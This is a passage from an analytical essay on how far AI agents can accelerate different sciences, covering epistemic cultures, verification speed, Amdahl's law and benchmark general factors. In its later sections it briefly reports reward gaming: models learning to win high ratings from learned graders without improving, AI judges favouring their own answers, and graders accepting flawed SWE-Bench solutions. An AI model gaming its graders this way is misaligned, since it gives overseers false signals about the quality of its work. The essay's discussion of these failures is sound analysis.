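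Hacking's styles don't match university departments. Palaeontologists use laboratory methods to date old bones, and almost everyone uses statistics. An agent that had mastered statistics could use it in both psychology and particle physics, but it might have to start again when it moved from computer work to lab work within a single field. We would then expect AI to speed up some parts of biology much more than others. This fits fairly well with AlphaFold's early success at predicting protein shapes while animal experiments changed little.

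Hacking also thought that an individual investigator is often comfortable working in only one style. That may be due more to the length of a human career than to the styles themselves.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physics and molecular biology by watching people work in both fields. Her essay *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* contrasts physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, with molecular biologists. She later developed the comparison in a book, *Epistemic Cultures* (1999).

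The physicists spent little time collecting data. Between 1987 and 1990, the collider experiments had four periods of data-taking, each about four months long, in projects that could last up to twenty years. Most of the remaining work went into designing, building and understanding the detector. The physicists needed to know the detector so well because nearly everything it registers is uninteresting. In the search for the Z particle in the early 1980s, they kept less than one event in ten billion. In a later search for the top quark, they expected about 40 real cases among six million candidates. They told Knorr Cetina that a raw measurement means nothing by itself. To get a result, they had to compare it with a simulation that included the theory and the quirks of the detector.

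Molecular biologists, by contrast, work by what she calls "blind variation and selection by success". When a procedure fails, they tend to try variants until one works rather than find out why the first failed. This makes sense when another attempt takes a day and a few test tubes, though it would seem wasteful to a physicist whose detector took years to build.

Research agents would probably help these two groups with different parts of their work. Much of the physicists' study of their own detector consists of software and simulation, which agents handle well, though the timing of new data still depends on the collider's schedule. In molecular biology, an agent can suggest a hundred variants of a procedure, but a person or robot has to carry out each one. Two sciences are a small sample, but they are enough to show that experimental work involves different activities in different fields.

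### Trading between fields

Fields with different concepts can still work together. The historian Peter Galison explained how with an idea from linguistics. Peoples who trade without a common language often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that covers little more than the trade. If later generations grow up speaking it, it can develop into a full language, called a creole. Galison argued that scientists do something similar in what he called trading zones. Experimenters and theorists in physics may mean quite different things by "particle", but they can agree on how to compare data with a calculation.

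Hacking says that a specialist in one style often borrows a sturdy set of techniques from another. His example is the statistical "cookbooks" that psychologists and particle physicists use. With a cookbook and a computer package, a researcher can do statistics without understanding them, which saves a lot of time but also leads to some bad statistics.

A language model seems well suited to interpreting in such a zone. It could explain to Suppes what his daughter's journal meant, in whatever terms he liked. Even Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, who doubt that present agents can do natural science alone, accept that a model can connect the literatures of two fields whose researchers don't read each other's work. They compare this to how Claude Shannon founded information theory by combining probability with electrical engineering.

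In a human trading zone, each side knows its own field and notices when an exchange has gone wrong, but a single model translating between the fields can produce a fluent translation that neither side has checked. The model also translates only what people have written down, while experimenters in a trading zone contribute a good deal by being there to say that a proposed measurement won't work. An AI interpreter should therefore be most useful where experts from both fields use its output, and less useful as a replacement for them.

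### The case against AI scientists

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make the most detailed case that current agents lack the natural scientist's craft. They argue that agents cannot do natural science without people, and that bigger models and better surrounding software will not be enough to change this. They think AI works well as a "co-scientist", and they exempt mathematics because a proof assistant returns a verdict or a detailed error within seconds. Their running example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid that carries ions inside a battery.

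Bisht and colleagues begin with the choice of problem. AI works best with quantities that are easy to measure, so people who use it tend to choose problems that involve them. For example, an AI system can propose battery materials that conduct ions well, but a chemist still has to judge whether the batteries are limited by conductivity, by manufacturing, or by stability where the material meets the electrode. As evidence of a general drift, they cite the study of 41 million papers, which found that AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

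They also argue that the models have learned from a misleading record. Published papers leave out tacit laboratory knowledge, such as which recipes need adjustments, and they leave out most failures. Several groups may have tried the same family of battery materials and given up without publishing, and a model trained on every paper on the subject would have no information about those attempts.

Another premise is that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. To test this, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning, repeated answers from one model scored 0.72 for the materials papers, and answers from different companies' models scored 0.64. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9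 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

This is good evidence that asking several models adds little variety, but weaker evidence that models are less varied than scientists, because the comparison was only between models. The answers were also all about the same paper, which would make anyone's answers look somewhat alike.

The last part of the case is that agents handle evidence poorly. Bisht and colleagues cite tests by Ríos-García and others covering more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the software around it for 1.5%, which suggests that better software alone won't fix the problem. Better models still might, and these tests predate the models of autumn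 2026.

People who hold this view cite GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for materials science, as an example of how wide the gap between prediction and practice can be. GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which laboratories had independently made 736 by the time of publication. Two materials scientists assessed whether the proposed crystals were new, possible to make and useful, and found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests.

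Bisht and colleagues go too far when they say that current agents have no way to revise their models based on physical results. The optics system described earlier, which proposed a mechanism and then confirmed it on real equipment, looks like at least a partial exception. But optics experiments are quick and easy to automate, while new battery materials can take months to make.

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2026) goes further in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, concluding that AI may never be able to automate science. One premise is that AI models have access to the world only through datasets that people have built. Buccella argues that AlphaFold, for example, only makes it easier to analyse what people already know. The other premise is that science is a social practice. Its results have authority because communities of people with shared goals have argued about them and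 agreed on standards.

The premise about datasets is not enough to establish Buccella's conclusion. AI systems also learned mathematics from human writing, and they have since proved theorems that no human had. An agent connected to an instrument can collect measurements that are in no existing dataset. The social premise is harder to dismiss, but it is partly about what deserves to be called science. A field could move ten times faster while people still set its goals and debated its results, and that debate would limit the speed-up only once it became the slowest step.

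Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that the main barriers are institutional. They say universities give little credit for organizing data, so the data stay scattered in incompatible formats. In one project, matching up nine files from a cancer imaging archive took 329.5 hours over six months, and only 41 data fields appeared in three or more of the files. Access to computing power is also unequal. According to figures they cite, African researchers wait six days for a cycle of work that takes 30 minutes in the G7 countries.

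Channing and Ghosh add that machine learning researchers often look for accurate predictions, while other scientists often look for mechanisms. They mention a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately but got the forces wrong, so it had not found Newton's law of gravity. A model that predicts rainfall from the seasonal pattern has a similar weakness, since it may stop being accurate when the climate changes.

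If Channing and Ghosh are right, much of the separation between fields comes from habits and budgets, which people could change. They also point out that many fields share some problems. For example, faster ways to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change in space and time, would help research on fluids, heat and the climate. In 2025, they dismissed the AI scientist as a myth, which is harder to do after the results of 2026. Their points about data don't depend on that judgement, although agents may now be able to do jobs like the file matching.

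### One learner and many languages

A single agent might still master all the sciences even if the disunity theorists are right that they share no laws, categories or method. Finnish and Japanese are unrelated, and knowing one helps little with the other, but a person can learn both by hearing and reading enough of each. Language models have learned dozens of languages in much the same way.

Fodor remarks in a note to his paper that the words of ordinary languages cut across the categories of physics just as scientific terms do. Children learn the word "money" without a physical definition, and so do language models. Multiple realizability stops an agent from deriving economics from physics, but not from learning it from economic examples.

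The argument becomes clearer with some symbols. Say that an agent starting from nothing needs nᵢ examples to learn field i. If the fields have nothing in common, learning all of them takes

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + ...

examples. This sum defeats human beings, who have time for one or two fields. It is much less of a problem for a system that can read most of what people have published. The agent gets stuck only in a field where the number of available examples, aᵢ, is smaller than nᵢ. So disunity predicts a stall where examples are scarce or where nobody has recorded them, and it gives no reason to expect one anywhere else.

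Languages are another example. Scholars could pronounce Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy, long before they could understand much of it, because most of the surviving texts are short epitaphs and no well-documented language is closely related to it. A few pages in a language related to Latin would have been much easier to understand.

Much the same happens with scientific data. Channing and Ghosh describe a typical cancer study as having measurements of 10,000 genes from only 100 patients. Suppose an agent models a tumour's growth as the sum of each gene's contribution and tries to estimate those contributions. It has 100 equations for 10,000 unknowns, so infinitely many answers usually fit the data perfectly. To choose among them, it needs more information. Other fields can supply it if cancers resemble one another or if chemistry rules out most of the answers. If each cancer works in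 its own way, the agent needs more patients. In practice, the dispute about unity therefore matters most for fields that are short of examples.

Defenders of disunity can reply that this describes a large part of science. Suppes argued that in almost all science, written reports of experiments are unavoidably and radically incomplete, even when the work is careful. They can only hint at what the experimenter did and saw, and he compared writing them to describing a tennis player's backhand in words. Bisht and colleagues emphasize that failed experiments mostly go unreported. Some of the most important results also have no precedent in the record. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that was impossible under the accepted theory of crystals. A system trained on the literature of the time might well have discarded the result as an error. Many human experts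 rejected it too, and Shechtman did not receive the Nobel Prize until 2011.

This reply is right about the current record, but the record can change. A video shows a backhand much better than words can describe it, and Bisht and colleagues propose filming laboratory procedures with comments by experienced researchers. They also want agents to register every hypothesis before testing it, so that failures are recorded. They cite an encouraging study from 2016, in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals, taken from laboratory notebooks. The model then chose conditions for making new compounds of the same kind more successfully than experienced chemists did. It is less certain how much of a craft a recording can capture, and Harry Collins's studies of laboratory skill give some reason for doubt.

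Other gaps are harder to fill because the missing examples don't exist yet. For instance, there are no results from an economic policy that no country has tried. A lack of precedents can't be the whole obstacle, however, since nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis either. An agent can produce its own examples in mathematics by attempting proofs and checking them, thousands of times a day if necessary, but it can't produce them nearly as fast in medicine or economics.

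## The view that feedback sets the speed

On the third view, most of the gap in speed between the sciences comes from how quickly and reliably researchers can check their results. Feedback limits how fast a field can move, where feedback means any signal from which a researcher, human or machine, can learn whether a result is right or useful. If so, it matters less whether research is one skill or many.

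Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, explains this view using Karl Popper's idea that science advances by conjectures and refutations. Agents can now produce conjectures quickly and easily, but in most fields refutations are still slow and expensive, so "the lab sets the pace". For example, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team took most of a decade to work out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. When Penadés described the problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent in 2024, it returned five ranked hypotheses within two days, and the first was the team's own unpublished answer. According to the essay, having this idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognize the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments.

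If this view is right, the gap will close only where checking gets faster. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove validation delays, and that formal and theoretical subjects will probably gain most at first.

### Four properties of a check

Checks differ in accuracy, cost, speed and safety. The table gives rough ratings for six of them. Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

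| Check | Accuracy | Cost | Delay | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Near-perfect for the statement as written | Very low | Seconds to hours | Safe |
| Program test | Good for the cases it covers | Very low | Seconds to minutes | Safe on an isolated computer |
| Training loss | Precise about prediction, weaker about usefulness | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Minutes to months | Usually safe |
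| Laboratory assay | Fair for cells, poorer for patients | Moderate | Hours to weeks | Mostly safe |
| Clinical trial | Good for the outcomes it measures | Very high | Years | Patients bear some risk |
| Conceptual argument | Uncertain, since experts may disagree | Mainly experts' time | Days to decades | Safe to discuss, but risky to rely on if wrong |

Even for a formal proof, somebody has to translate the mathematician's question into Lean, and if the translation is slightly off, the agent has proved the wrong theorem. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how hard they are to fool, with proof assistants first, then program tests, then physical instruments and simulators, and a model's own judgement last. The check on the translation into Lean ranks far down this list, although the check on the proof itself ranks at the top. They warn that people tend to extend their trust in the well-checked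 part of a result to the rest of it. For example, a telescope can confirm that an agent was right to observe a certain object, while nothing confirms what the agent says about the object's spectrum.

If an idea can be checked well enough, nobody needs to trust its source. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, gives the example of a neural network that found patterns in the mathematics of knots. The network's reasoning was opaque, but this didn't matter once mathematicians had proved the theorems it suggested. By contrast, Luo and others examined two systems that write whole papers on machine learning and found faults, such as favourable choices of dataset, that someone who saw only the finished paper could easily miss.

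Often the only way to check a conceptual argument is for other people to think about it, a method that the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* calls "comparatively underpowered".

Some feedback is too dangerous to collect. Doctors can't give patients a dangerous dose of a drug to measure the harm, and *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that some alignment tasks are also unsafe to verify.

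### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a given theorem or making a program run twice as fast, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done it. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines fuzzy tasks as those for which AI developers find it hard to generate a training signal. Its example is writing a good summary, which should be accurate, coherent and interesting, though readers differ about what is interesting. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed as well as divided.

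A crisp task, such as finding out whether a drug reduces deaths over ten years, can still be slow. Judging whether a paper's introduction is dull is a fuzzy task, but a reader can form an opinion in a minute. Robots and better instruments can help with slow, crisp tasks, but they won't settle what makes a theory illuminating. Most research projects include both crisp and fuzzy tasks. In mathematics, for example, checking a proof is crisp, while choosing a theorem worth proving is fuzzy.

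### Two uses for a cheap check

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Under Wei's verifier's law, the easier a task is to check, the more easily AI developers can train a model to do it. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on Wei's post, lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: there is an objective answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and the score shows which of two imperfect answers is better. A scientific hypothesis, by contrast, may take an afternoon to propose and years to test.

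A quick check helps, first, in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a thousand attempts give the model about ten successes to learn from. If a check takes one second, a single computer can check all thousand in 17 minutes. If each check is a week-long experiment and the laboratory can run 50 at a time, checking them takes 20 weeks, and training a model usually takes far more than a thousand attempts. A graded score, which gives partial credit, also helps, because a model that fails every attempt learns nothing if all of them are simply marked wrong.

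The same check is useful again after training, as a filter. If each attempt has a chance q of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 1% and n = 500, this is about 99%. A model that gets only 1% of its attempts right can therefore solve the problem almost every time, as long as something picks out a correct attempt. But that check has to be very accurate. On average, 5 of the 500 attempts are right and 495 are wrong. A check that lets through 1% of wrong answers will accept about five of them, so roughly half of the accepted answers will be wrong. A proof checker is therefore much more useful than a reviewer who is right 99% of the time.

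AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, repeats this kind of filtering. It generates many programs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to produce the next batch. The company's mathematics agent, Aletheia, uses a less certain filter, a second model that reads proofs written in ordinary language and sends mistakes back for correction. In February 2026, according to Google DeepMind, Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a public challenge. So an informal check can be useful, at least in a field where mistakes are fairly easy to find.

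### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Neither use of a cheap check shortens an experiment. By Amdahl's law, if agents make a share f of a project's time a times shorter, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/a).

Suppose that agents can speed up 95% of the work in one field, perhaps a theoretical one, and 40% in another, perhaps an experimental one. These shares are only illustrative.

| How much faster agents make their share of the work (a) | Speed-up when f = 0.95 | Speed-up when f = 0.4 |
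|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 17 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 20 | 1.7 |

While the agents are weak, the two fields have similar speed-ups, but at a = 100 the first field's speed-up is ten times the second's. Better agents therefore widen the gap if they only get faster at the work they already do. To narrow it, they have to take on work they couldn't do before. If f in the slower field rose from 0.4 to 0.7, its speed-up at a = 100 would rise from 1.7 to 3.3.

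*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing a design and an agent makes that step 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. The paper adds that real projects don't happen strictly one step after another. If a compulsory review is on Tuesday, a team that would have been ready on Monday gains nothing by being ready the Friday before. In such cases even Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup.

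Medical researchers have a better idea of the real shares. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, consider a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting time that nobody can shorten. They assume that very advanced AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes

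24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months,

a tenfold speed-up. Waiting for biology takes up 8% of the original project and 83% of the accelerated one. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the project takes about a year.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the best published results on particular tasks. Of the eight senior researchers consulted, seven thought the factors too high for generating hypotheses and for carrying out experiments. One pointed out that a study of an intervention's effect after three months takes at least three months. Eight people are a small sample, and they were judging a technology that doesn't exist yet, but they knew where the time in their own projects had gone.

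Some steps in research are slow because of natural processes, such as the growth of a tumour, but others are slow because of how institutions work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, though other research suggests that a reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper in each round. Approval by an ethics committee takes 50 to 138 days on average. Institutions could cut most of this waiting if they wanted to.

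### Weak links

Economists have a general version of this argument. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe an economy whose tasks are "weak links", meaning that each one is essential and a great deal of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared production to the space shuttle Challenger, which a single faulty seal destroyed. In a simple version, total output Y depends on the output of each task as follows:

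1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + ...

If two tasks each have an output of 2, total output is 1. Making the first task's output infinite raises the total only to 2, the output of the other task. This is Amdahl's law again if 1/Yᵢ is the time that task i takes.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they themselves call "heroic". But it fits the table above, where raising f helps the slow field more than raising a does.

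In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea of weak links to research. In one of his examples, a third of a research budget goes on machines, and progress becomes only 2.25 times faster when those machines become infinitely good at their tasks. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, since a third of the work now takes no time. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the remaining work, which gives another factor of 1.5. This second gain depends on whether more money can speed up the remaining work, which it usually can if the delay is a shortage of technicians, but not if researchers are waiting for mice to age.

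On the same assumptions, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however good it is at the others. Jones concludes that superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously but have only a modest effect on drug development or particle physics. He takes his estimate of the bottlenecks' strength from an earlier study of hundreds of fields. That study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve.

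Human decisions can be the weak link, just as laboratory work can. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about future growth to how seriously economists take weak links. Someone who expects AI to take over nearly every task soon has less reason to worry about them.

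### More discoveries from the same laboratory

Agents may also help researchers choose better ideas to test, a gain that Amdahl's law leaves out. If a laboratory tests 100 ideas a year and 10% succeed, it makes ten discoveries. If AI raises the success rate to 20%, the laboratory makes twenty without running any experiment faster. In the field where f was 0.4 and the speed-up 1.7, doubling the success rate as well would bring the total speed-up to about 3.3.

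Google DeepMind describes a small case in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University and the company's Co-Scientist agent each picked existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz picked two, drawing on the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate, and the company reporting the result also makes the agent. Still, the case shows how an agent can help a laboratory by suggesting what to test, even if it doesn't operate the equipment.

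A field in which 10% of tested ideas succeed can gain at most a factor of ten from choosing better ideas to test, and one in which half succeed can gain at most a factor of two. Testing only safe ideas is an easy way to raise the success rate. It would produce more discoveries, but duller ones. Google DeepMind's researchers note that an agent tuned to avoid errors can drift towards what people already know.

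Agents might also replace a slow test with a quick prediction, but predictions are often least reliable where nobody has measured anything similar. Mo cites an analysis of 74 structures of a large family of cell receptors, many of which are drug targets. AlphaFold 3, a later version of Google DeepMind's protein model, got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the molecules that attach to them, and drug designers need to know those positions. Other researchers have found errors even in AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions. Such predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but researchers still need the experiments.

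### What biologists are able to measure

Faster experiments help less if they measure the wrong things. Ying Kejun, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, discussed this problem at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in China on 13 September 2026 (季, 2026, *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？*). Ying argued that mathematical symbols capture almost everything about the objects mathematicians study, while natural scientists can work only with what they can measure. AlphaFold's training data were unusually good in this respect, because the positions of a protein's atoms directly reflect its structure.

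Most of biology has no equivalent. Single-cell RNA sequencing, a popular method, records how active each gene in a cell is at one moment. Ying compared training a model on such data to training it on a book's letter counts instead of its text. The words "listen" and "silent" have the same letter counts, and two cells with similar gene activity could be doing different things. A robot that ran this measurement a thousand times faster would produce a thousand times as much data with the same limitation. To learn how cells work, biologists may need new instruments as much as faster ones, and inventing an instrument is itself research with slow feedback.

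Zhang Linfeng, who founded the Chinese company DP Technology, proposed at the forum that scientists develop a formal language for scientific reasoning, similar to Lean for mathematics. It would have to handle probabilities, so it could show whether a conclusion follows from the evidence but not whether the evidence is good.

### Is AI research easy enough to check?

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and biology. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, that its results can be checked well enough for AI to automate it. Companies can set an agent small, self-contained tasks, such as training a little model to a given loss as fast as possible, and have a computer score the result. These tasks suit AI better than mathematics does in one respect, because partial progress toward a goal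 such as halving a model's training time is measurable, whereas someone trying to prove a theorem often has no idea how close they are. Separate improvements in training also tend to add up. Greenblatt expected agents' ability to apply what they learn on small tasks to full-scale AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

Dwarkesh Patel, the host, doubted that the important ideas work like this. One of them was scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss. Researchers could eventually check that these laws helped them train better models, but somebody first had to think of looking for them, and no quick test would have led them to do so. Greenblatt replied that ideas in AI are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that agents mostly lack good judgement about the details of experiments. Both may be right. Confirming that a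 change lowers a small model's loss costs little, but confirming that it also helps a very large model can take a very expensive training run.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects more broadly that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would get better at the company's own tests without getting much better at anything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. As evidence, Reed notes that the human maintainers of the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming. Programming is one of the easiest activities to test. Reed thinks the data needed for running a company or designing a weapon mostly don't exist until someone tries the thing in the real world.

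Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. Also, according to the SWE-Bench figure, more than half of the accepted solutions were good enough, so optimizing for an imperfect test still has some use. The argument works best against the idea that automating AI research would be enough to speed up every other science. It is much weaker when applied to agents that work with laboratories, because experiments also put them in contact with the real world.

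### Concepts that take a century to prove their worth

Some of the slowest feedback is in mathematics. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who makes the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed the origins of group theory, the study of symmetry. Mathematicians had general formulas for solving equations with powers up to x⁴, and had looked for one for equations with x⁵ for centuries. Lagrange studied what happens when one swaps an equation's solutions, but this didn't settle the question. About fifty years later, Abel proved that no such formula exists. Galois then found a deeper explanation in terms of symmetry, but the French academy rejected his papers, which Sanderson concedes were not very coherent.

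A proof checker would have accepted both Abel's proof and a complete version of Galois's, but it couldn't have shown that Galois's contained the beginnings of a new field, group theory. Patel suggested that the feedback on group theory took about a hundred years, until it became useful in physics and cryptography. Sanderson agreed that mathematicians took about that long to settle on the idea, but noted that people thought general relativity was a good theory right away. So the delay varies, and a good judge can sometimes shorten it.

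If new concepts drive mathematics in the long run, AI may speed it up less than the number of solved problems suggests. Sanderson didn't expect a benchmark for good conjectures, and thought the change would show up instead in how mathematicians talk about working with AI. Mathematicians also have to absorb the new proofs, and Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, fears "proof indigestion".

### Progress without a clean check

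The main problem for the feedback view is that AI models have also improved at tasks that nobody can check cleanly. For example, they write better prose than they did a few years ago, even though no program can mark an essay reliably. Current models are best at tasks with very quick feedback, but Greenblatt said that they don't seem like narrow savants. They are reasonably good at the rest of research, where they can match a mediocre human researcher in machine learning. Greenblatt thought that their taste and intuition were already "not complete garbage" and were improving.

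A defender of the feedback view can reply that these tasks do have feedback, because people rate the models' answers and companies train other models to imitate the raters, which makes ratings cheap. But a model can learn to get high ratings from such a grader without doing the task better. Ding and colleagues report that AI judges tend to favour long answers and their own answers. They also cite work that found a "reliability cliff", a sharp drop in how often a grader is right once a computer can't check the answer mechanically.

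This reply makes the view more plausible but also vaguer, because almost any improvement could be attributed to some kind of feedback. To be worth testing, the view should predict that models improve fastest where checking is easy and accurate, and that on fuzzy tasks they improve more slowly as they approach the level of the people or models who judge them. If a model trained only on proofs and programs became much better than biologists at choosing biology experiments, that would be strong evidence against the view.

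## Does skill in one field carry over to another?

Suppose an AI company trains a model until it is much better at writing proofs. If research is one general skill, the model should also get better at chemistry. If each field requires its own skills, it should be about as good at chemistry as before. If improvement in a field depends mainly on feedback, the model will get better at chemistry once the company finds a quick way to check chemical answers, and probably not much sooner.

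People who say that AI's research skill is general may mean one of three different things. They may mean that models that are good at one field tend to be good at others, that training in one field improves performance in another, or that an agent can finish real projects in fields nobody tuned it for. A model can be good at both mathematics and chemistry because its developer trained it in both, even if training in one didn't help with the other. And a model that answers chemistry questions better after training on mathematics may still be unable to finish a chemistry project.

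### One factor behind many test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and proposed that a single ability, g, explains this. In human test results, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same statistics to AI, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

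The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales the columns so that each varies equally, then looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of the total variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

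The share ranges from 20% for five unrelated benchmarks to 100% for five that rank models identically. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, which by this formula means a typical correlation of about 0.88. Analyses with more benchmarks found smaller shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer cites a study that found 66% for 591 models on twelve benchmarks.

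The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulty is that different models have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the solution, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

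S(a(C − D)),

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The index predicts most scores well using a single number for each model. This is stronger evidence of a general capability than the fact that the index can be calculated, since the calculation assumes that each model has a single capability. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks directly and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank in programming therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another programming test.

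Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated too, because older children have more of both. AI models have something like an age. A model from 2019 is bad at nearly everything and a model from 2025 is good at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that cover both years will agree about which is better, even if the skills have nothing to do with each other. Statisticians can remove the effect of release date t from the correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2 with the formula

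(r₁₂ − r₁ₜr₂ₜ) / √((1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²)).

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with release date, controlling for release date reduces the correlation between them to 0.25. The 0.8 is made up, but the example shows how much of the general factor could come from time alone. Krakauer adds that models learn from much the same internet text, and that companies train with the well-known benchmarks in mind.

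One remedy is to compare only models of about the same age. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from the period after that, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The last figure rests on four models, far too few to tell whether the decline means that models are becoming more specialised.

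Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the general factor. That factor, the first component, accounts for only about half the variation in its data. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it is interpretable. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the author's saw the list and said "it's Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, but this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

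Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a company that raises it improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and companies pay to raise them all because customers want them all. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last, as Alpöge's work with it on the Riemann hypothesis showed, but outsiders can't tell whether this was because Claude became generally better or because Anthropic trained it on more mathematics. Some specialisation remains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind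 it overall but three points ahead in software.

### Is intelligence one thing or many?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers interpret the same data differently because they disagree about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to its own environment, and that ranking them makes no sense.

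Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist view a formula. They define an agent's intelligence as

Σ wᵢVᵢ,

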